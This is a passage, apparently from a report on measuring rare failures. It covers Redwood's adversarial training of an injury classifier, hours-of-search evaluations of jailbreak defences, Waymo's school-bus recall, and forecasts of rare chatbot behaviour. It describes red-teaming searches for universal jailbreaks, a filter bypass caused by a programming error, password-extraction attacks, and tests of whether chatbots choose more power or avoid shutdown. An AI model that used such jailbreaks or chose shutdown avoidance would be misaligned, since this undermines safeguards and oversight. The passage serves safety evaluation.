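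By the team's definition, the second classifier missed three snippets and the others missed two each. If only the clear case counts, the first three classifiers missed one each and the final one missed none. These numbers are too small to rank the classifiers under either definition, but they show that changing the definition can affect the result as much as any of the retraining did.

Disagreement was more common on the attack examples. Contractors in the first round were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, but labellers judged just 46% of those in the training data injurious. For the tool-assisted rewrites, the share was 62% in the training data and 84% in the test data. Part of that rise may come from a misunderstanding with the labelling company, which left out the "unsure" option for the test data, so labellers marked many borderline rewrites as injurious.

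The search times also depend on the definition of an injury. The researchers divided the total time spent by the number of successful rewrites, and they counted a rewrite as a success only if labellers agreed that it contained an injury. A stricter definition would have produced fewer successes and longer search times for the same classifier.

Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had used two definitions of failure. They would have evaluated the filter with a narrow one, limited to failures that nobody would dispute, and trained it with a wider one, so that it also learned to reject text that came close to the failures that mattered. The project instead used the wide definition for both.

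### The team's more cautious reading

The project aimed to build a filter that, as far as its makers could tell, never failed. Four months after the paper first appeared, dmz wrote in a post that the team had fallen well short and that its original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random text nor removed the blatant failures. The team didn't regard this as proof that adversarial training cannot work, because the team's own choices might explain the result.

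One of those choices was to use a small model with few attack examples. About 6,000 of the examples were written by people, and the classifier did not learn to recognise them as injurious. In a follow-up test, the team counted a snippet as injurious only if its score was above 0.5. The classifier then accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites that the team had held back from training, although most of them were injurious. It could block such rewrites only because the actual threshold was hundreds of times lower than 0.5.

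The attacks were also narrow, because contractors found a handful of tactics that worked and kept using them. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of these rewrites without getting better at recognising injuries. If so, the longer search times would mostly reflect resistance to one style of attack. The post suggests retraining after many small batches of attacks, so that each tactic stops working soon after contractors discover it and they have to find new ones. It also suggests rewarding contractors for finding blatant injuries.

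Quintin Pope objected in the comments that GPT-3 classified the exploding-eyes example as violent when he prompted it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the example came from an attack on a different model. He said the relevant test would be how easily someone could find a failure in GPT-3 by attacking it with the same tools. Pope agreed that this would be interesting to know, and added that GPT-3 had got the example wrong when he asked for an answer without intermediate steps.

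### Search effort as a measure since 2025

Developers now use search effort to evaluate chatbot safeguards, especially safeguards meant to withhold help with biological and chemical weapons. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such searches. Anthropic protected a chatbot with two filters, one for users' messages and one for its answers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company's own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 183 active participants over two months. None got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with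 a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

One participant at first seemed to have succeeded, because a programming error let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the filter. But a user would still have received the text, so an evaluation of the whole system should count it.

By the rule of three, 3,000 hours of searching without a success give a 95% upper bound of about one success per 1,000 hours, but only if every hour has the same chance of success. Searchers learn as they go, and 3,000 hours divided among 183 people is only about 16 hours each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later search against a system of the same two-filter design. Testers found four universal jailbreaks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, so many short searches are a poor substitute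 for a few long ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also counted serious failures per query, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The two-filter system had 13 in 695,000 queries. A new filter, which read each answer together with the question, had two in 226,000, less than half the two-filter system's rate. The combined total of 15 failures is far below the 68 needed to detect a halving reliably. If the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time.

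The two measures can also give different results. A cheaper version of the new filter had almost the same number of serious failures per query, but testers found them sooner, after an average of 33 hours. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the cheaper version. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the paid testing alone would have missed this weakness.

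The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. This suggests real progress, but the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the longer one required a new method. Search times can fall sharply once someone publishes a working attack. They also vary by subject: *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. By May 2026, Davies's team at the institute needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). As of its 2025 report,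 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Better experimental design makes attackers' effort easier to compare. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which 40 people attacked one model at five settings for how much computation it used before answering. The researchers hid the setting, randomised the order and rotated the testers, then measured the average number of attempts per failure. The model was clearly weakest at the lowest setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to include safeguards such as account bans in the measured effort. Testers keep their accounts, but each ban increases their recorded time by however long a separate team took to get around one.

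Controls like these make a comparison between two systems fairer, but they don't establish that either system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that results can depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model can use. Hours of effort are most informative when the danger is a person deliberately searching for a failure, because they give some idea of how long that person would take to find one.

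## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Testers can search for a chatbot's failures, but most failures of a driverless taxi happen in ordinary traffic and are found only if somebody notices them. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. During the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. In Texas, where most of the publicly documented cases occurred, other vehicles must stop and wait while a bus shows these signals.

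### An update that caused a new fault

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed on 10 December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software has features that stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

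The fault was a regression introduced by an intended improvement. Each part might have passed its own test, since moving out of a bus's way is usually right and the new predictions may have been better on average. The failure appeared when the two interacted beside a stopped school bus. Catching it in advance would have required retesting behaviour around school buses after changing a different part of the software.

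The car had usually noticed the bus, since the car was already stopping or waiting when it made the mistake, so more pictures of school buses might not have helped much. Waymo does not blame missing examples in the recall report or say whether the new prediction method came with new training data.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus pulled in its stop arm. In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. With the correction, cars no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around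 buses.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. A recall of this kind is a formal notice to the regulator. All the vehicles already had the new software when Waymo filed the notice, and none had to be taken to a workshop.

### How the passes came to light

Waymo's monitoring found the event of 22 September, which did not lead to a citation. Somebody filmed a different event in Atlanta the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. The car drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA learned of this from the news media and opened an investigation on 17 October, when it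 had one incident on file. It considered earlier incidents very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review video from its buses. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a senior officer in the district's police force said that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The district had video of the passes because it uses bus cameras to ticket human drivers who ignore the stop arm. All 519 of its buses have these cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had found 12 passes by Waymo cars by late October, as NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports, and 19 by 20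 November.

If the buses had carried no cameras, the public would probably have known about one car in Atlanta and little or nothing about Austin. A bus driver watching children cross the road may not notice that a passing car has no one at the wheel, or may see no reason to report it. Waymo might still have found the fault, since it caught the first known event through its own monitoring. But the district was also sending Waymo its camera-based tickets, and the recall report does not show what the engineers learned from the tickets and what they learned from the cars.

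The cameras mattered even more after the correction, because they let people outside the company check whether the illegal passes had stopped. But counts that depend on cameras are hard to compare between cities. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports 19 recorded violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. A city may have no recorded violations because the cars there commit fewer of them or because its school buses have no cameras.

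### The dispute over the November correction

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin district that it had updated its software to improve how its cars behave around school buses. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), that it had counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating in the early morning and late afternoon, when children travel, but Waymo declined.

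Those five passes are weak evidence about the corrected software, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old version. Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 passes was on 14 November. The district had good reason to feel misled, but judging the correction would require knowing which version each car was running. NHTSA asked Waymo for that information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December.

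Later passes are more informative because they came after the installation was complete, and they show that the correction had not ended the problem. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports one on 1 December, when the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more in December and one on 12 January. This brought the district's total to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, although Education Week (2026) gives 23. Another pass, on 14 January, involved a bus on a route for children with special needs.

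In early December the district and Waymo had also held a four-hour joint session in a car park that the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, had offered. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. The session could have shown how well the cars recognise the lights and stop arms on different buses. It was less suited to reproducing the recalled fault, in which a car misjudged whether it was holding up a priority vehicle, because a car park has little of the moving traffic in which such judgements arise. The later violations are also no evidence of whether the session helped, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

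In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query", a review of whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises the filing. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it kept the total confidential. The agency will also examine what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a statement also reported in St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

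### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has published the fullest public account of a single case in which a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

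Waymo's remote assistance workers advise its cars when the software's confidence is low. The car sent one of these workers, who was in Michigan, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another human driver passed the bus, and the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

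The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. According to its preliminary account, though, the decisive error was different from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly and sent a worker the right question, but the worker answered it incorrectly. Changing how the software weighs the risk of blocking a bus would not have corrected that answer. Waymo could instead make the software rely less on such answers when the car's own sensors detect flashing lights, or give the worker a clearer view.

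Other passes may have had different causes. NewsNation reports that in some of the Austin videos the cars did not stop at all, while the recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off. Waymo told NewsNation that the Atlanta bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from there. If so, perception was part of the problem in that case.

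The dates also suggest more than one cause. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's 19 passes fall between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Waymo dated its first known event to 22 September and attributed only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the Austin passes are missing from its list. If any of those seven happened in August, before most cars had the new release, something else probably caused the August passes.

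This makes it harder to judge the correction. If it removed the recalled fault completely but remote workers caused passes as before, the district would still have seen violations. Waymo could then fairly say that the correction had worked, and the district could fairly say that the cars were still unsafe around its buses. To settle both questions, investigators would need to know the cause of each pass as well as the total number of passes.

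### Why the counts do not give a rate

The Austin counts are too small to show reliably whether the rate of passes fell. There were 19 passes between 19 August and 14 November, or about 1.5 a week, the figure in the district's letter. There were six between 18 November and 14 January, or 0.7 a week. That is a fall of about half, but the second period included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the holidays took up three of its eight weeks, the rate was about 1.1 per school week, and the fall was only a quarter. With so few events, either difference could be chance. Even with equal exposure, reliably detecting a halving would take about 68 failures, far more than the 25 recorded here.

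The federal statement that most incidents came after the correction compares two periods of very different lengths. Waymo finished installing the correction about nine weeks after the wide release of the faulty software. The first federal investigation then stayed open for almost another year, or roughly 35 school weeks. If the cars had met the same number of stopped buses each school week, a correction that cut the incident rate by 70% would still have left slightly more incidents after it than before. Waymo's fleet also grew during 2026, so its cars probably met more buses each week.

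In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its vehicles had met, but no figure for this exposure is public. An invented example shows how much the failure rate depends on it. In it, the authorities recorded 12 illegal passes before a correction and 18 after it. The table gives the failure rate per meeting under four sets of assumptions.

| Meetings with stopped buses, before and after | Share of illegal passes recorded, before and after | Failure rate, before and after | Effect |
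|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 24,000 | 50% and 50% | 0.60% and 0.15% | Down by three quarters |
| 4,000 and 6,000 | 50% and 50% | 0.60% and 0.60% | No change |
| 4,000 and 6,000 | 30% and 90% | 1.00% and 0.33% | Down by two thirds |
| 4,000 and 6,000 | 60% and 30% | 0.50% and 1.00% | Doubled |

All four rows fit the same 30 reports. The last two rows change the detection probability, which certainly changed in the real case. In mid-October 2025 NHTSA had one incident on file. By December it was demanding that Waymo report every incident it knew of from the past three years, journalists were following the story, and the Austin police were looking for Waymo cars in their footage. Detection was probably more consistent over time in the district's own count than in the federal one, because the district's cameras had been running since the start of term and staff could go back through the recordings.

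Waymo's claim of no citations since March is the best evidence of improvement. There were roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026, so at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Austin's cameras would have recorded about 30 passes. If they recorded none, then by the rule of three the new weekly rate is at most a tenth of the old one, with 95% confidence. Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, but a change in enforcement or a decision to route cars away from buses might. The claim also comes from Waymo itself. Fewer encounters with Waymo cars would protect children getting off buses as well as better driving in each encounter would, but would not show that the software had improved.

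Even if the cars do now behave well, the November correction may not be the main reason. Suppose nearly all the later incidents happened by the end of March, as Waymo's reply suggests. The majority of incidents, which NHTSA places after the correction, would then have occurred within about 15 school weeks, and the rest within about nine school weeks before the correction was complete. If exposure and detection were the same in both periods, the weekly rate that winter would have been at least 60% of the earlier rate. The correction would have removed at most about 40% of the passes, and later changes would account for the rest of the improvement. This estimate understates the correction's effect if exposure grew or detection improved, and overstates it if NHTSA also counted incidents from before September.

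Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that, after the correction, Waymo believed its cars did better than people around school buses. The Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August 2025, and the 20 passes by Waymo cars it had found by early December are equal to about 0.3% of that number. This would be a good result if Waymo's cars made up 1% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, but a bad one if they made up 0.1%.

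The district's police made their own comparison, noting that about 98% of people who received a ticket did not receive a second one that term, while Waymo kept getting them. This is partly unfair to Waymo, because a fleet encounters many more stopped buses in a term than one person does. But it is fair to expect a fix made after one ticket to reach every car, since the whole fleet runs much the same software.

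Waymo could use its cars' recordings to count their encounters with stopped school buses, but a count made by the software would miss any bus it had failed to recognise. If the school district's footage is complete enough, its staff could provide a check by sampling stops at random from before and after the correction and counting both the Waymo cars that waited properly and those that did not. The number of human drivers caught in each period would also help to adjust for holidays and broken cameras.

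### Flooded roads and construction zones

Another Waymo recall, from 2026, shows how reports can fall even if the software handles a situation no better than before. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Its interim remedy, applied the same day, was to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but it makes cars less likely to encounter floods, so a summer without flood incidents would not show that a car would now stop at deep water.

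The second recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had either put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The April measures may have worked well for planned closures with signs on the ramp but still not stopped cars from entering closed lanes between cones.

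Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so these were not 12 independent failures.

Waymo updated the software in the second half of June. In November it issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Closed freeway lanes had led to another recall within five months of the June update, though the new cases may have had a different cause. Austin police officers had already described the problem with hand signals in late 2025, when they told NewsNation that Waymo cars were driving around officers and ignoring their directions when the traffic light was green.

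### What Waymo's mileage can support

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's own death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before such cars went on sale or into service.

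Waymo's fleet is now much larger than the hypothetical one. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that October. At that pace, the total would have reached about 245 million miles by early December 2026, but it has probably passed 275 million because the fleet has grown.

Waymo's mileage is still too small for a firm conclusion about deaths. The national figure includes every death in a crash, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison must do the same for Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. That death counts, although the Waymo car did nothing wrong. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

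The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes causing injuries, including serious injuries. The cars can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault around school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from that fault, so the passes would not have appeared in crash statistics.

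Adding up the miles also assumes that the software stays the same. The release that introduced the fault came after the first 100 million miles, so those miles could not have revealed it. Littlewood's conservative rule for repaired software would count only the miles since the last change. The August release was in general use for about eight weeks, or about 16 million miles at the rate NHTSA gives. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was probably below 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. Starting from zero is too strict when most of the software carries over from one release to the next, but to count the earlier miles in full, Waymo would have to show that the latest change did not affect the relevant behaviour. On its own, a single release would take more than two and a half years to reach 275 million miles at two million miles a week.

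## Forecasting rare chatbot failures from near misses

Waymo can learn how its cars treat stopped school buses only when they encounter one, and each encounter ends in either a correct stop or an illegal pass. A chatbot's developers, however, can send the same query thousands of times, and a query that got a harmless reply at first may get a harmful one on the 500th attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use such near misses in a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

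### How the forecast works

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same query can produce different replies. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a reply to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. Developers can estimate p by sampling many replies and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, they can also calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens.

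Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p. A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to contain the worst query in 100,000, but it does show how quickly p rises between the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000. The forecast assumes that this rise continues in a regular way. It can't continue by a constant factor, because p would soon exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert p into a score,

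ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. The score increases with p but has no upper limit. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. They choose a and b by a least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, developers set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert the result back into p.

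Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. The scores for these two values of p are −1.93 and −1.53, so the score rises by about 0.41 each time queries become ten times rarer. The last two rows of the table extend this line to rarer queries.

| Share of queries | Score of at least | p of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
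| 1 in 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |

In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developers should expect about one query that produces the behaviour at least 13% of the time, although the worst query in their test did so only about 1% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the highest and lowest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many values follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family here by analogy with training, which predictably lowers a language model's average error. Picking the most effective of n queries is, like training, a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the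 line, but the case for using it depends on how well the line forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, trained only to be helpful, wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer to each. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. The unwanted behaviour was writing one fixed sentence that contained the answer, so they could calculate p with little compute. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

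They also forecast the share of queries with a p above some threshold, such as 50%. For this forecast, the behaviour was writing the key word of the answer. Finally, they forecast the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment would contain the sentence. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. If 10,000 queries each have a p of 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The table converts the average error on a logarithmic scale into a factor.

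| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through top ten | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in the deployment | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |

A minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the first figure. Forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both results describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests improved the line's forecasts much more than the baseline's. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

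The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

A model can give the same harmful information in many different words, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled at least 100 replies per query and checked each for a key word. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the forecast of the highest p was typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Using the highest p in the test as the forecast was wrong by a factor of three. When no test query had a p above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecast exceeded 50% about 75% of the time. This experiment is better evidence than the main one that the method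 can give a useful warning, although the deployments were small.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to provoke a failure. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a chatbot to its needs, and gave the chatbot multiple-choice questions that offered it more power or let it avoid being switched off. On individual questions, the line's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined several questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. A chatbot's choice between two printed options also may not reliably predict what it would do in a real task.

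All of the experiments used far fewer queries than the billions that a popular chatbot receives. With a test of 1,000 queries, the line is fitted to scores with frequencies between one in 100 and one in 1,000, a single factor of ten. A forecast for a billion queries would extend the line through six more factors of ten. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiments did not show whether the forecasts hold when users change their queries after seeing how the chatbot responds.

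### When the straight line misleads

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the line stays straight from the test to the deployment. If the scores of rarer queries level off, the forecast will be too high, and if they rise faster than the line, it will be too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of input that fail worst. If it doesn't, the line describes only the remaining kinds, and the forecast may be far too low. Even if both assumptions hold, a forecast from only ten scores will have a substantial error due to chance, which tends to make it too high when the line is fitted in the usual way.

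The test of the forecast used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The risk score came from the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The test covered eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, none of them retrained. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the typical forecast. Larger models were no more or less predictable than smaller ones.

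These tests contained only 44 prompts each, whereas Jones and colleagues used at least 100. The ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of each test, so the line describes fairly ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones. Schwarzer and Niekum studied a similar score, with deployments always ten times as large as the tests, and found that test size affected the forecasts. On average, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low, those from 5,000 were about right and those from 25,000 were too high. For reply length and an automatic toxicity rating, forecasts from 5,000 prompts were also too high on average, probably because those scores have an upper limit that the tests had not reached. The eleven failures show that the forecast can be badly wrong on real prompts, but not that it is always too low.

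The second assumption is especially important when developers use a forecast to judge retraining. Near misses seem ideal for this because developers don't have to wait for dozens of failures in real use. If p falls from 1% to 0.1% for some query, about a thousand replies from each version are usually enough to detect the difference. Suppose retraining cuts both test figures in the earlier example tenfold, to 0.01% and 0.1%. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 then falls from 13% to about 2%.

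But suppose that one query in 20,000 is of a kind the new training data did not cover, and still produces the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about five. The developers would forecast a highest p of 2% when the true figure was at least 50%. KataGo's developer faced a similar problem, because the rings he had collected did not represent the rings that the next attacker would build.

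### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common inputs are of little use for predicting its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They use the test scores to forecast the highest deployment scores, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

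Making a model worse can also make its failures easier to predict. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise an input's risk score. Other adjustments can still raise the score indirectly, so the researchers also measured the risk itself.

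One test of the method used a game in which a language model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would nearly always contain at least one. For a model with 600 million parameters, the method's training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to lower the risk reduced that error by a factor of less than six.

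Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters for these prompts. In a second experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform better. When the researchers added a correction learned from other sets of tasks, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

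Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt on toxic prompts shows that a risk score can improve while the system becomes useless. The measured probability of an offensive first word fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, but most replies from the models they checked consisted of asterisks. Ordinary training against the same score also ruined the replies. They do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

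They then tested a gentler version that limits how far the scores can move from their original values. On toxic prompts, it reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, and so the typical error by a factor of about 1.8. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This is the best evidence that the idea can work on real prompts, though the model was small and the improvement modest.

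Training against any score can make that score a worse measure. A model trained not to begin its reply with the password might reveal it later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and retrained versions of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, and the retrained model leaked it in none. The method requires training on sets of inputs as large as those seen in deployment, so it would mostly help developers who need many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum have not tried it on models above eight billion parameters or on behaviours that take a whole conversation to appear.

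### Testing risky inputs more often

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making failures common enough to observe. Testers draw risky inputs more often than users would send them, then give each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose one query in 1,000 is about a certain subject, and a chatbot fails on 10% of those queries and on no others. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests would probably reveal no failures. If half of the 1,000 tests are about the risky subject instead, testers should see about 50 failures. The subject comes up 500 times as often in these tests as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is therefore 50 × 1/500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

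The estimate can be badly wrong if the chatbot has a kind of failure that the testers did not think to sample more often. Suppose it also fails every time on a second subject, which makes up one query in 10,000. The true failure rate is then two in 10,000. The 500 tests outside the first subject have only about a 5% chance of including the second, so the estimate will be half the true rate about 95% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, a single failure from the second subject will make the estimate about ten times too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a developer who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low and see no sign of a problem.

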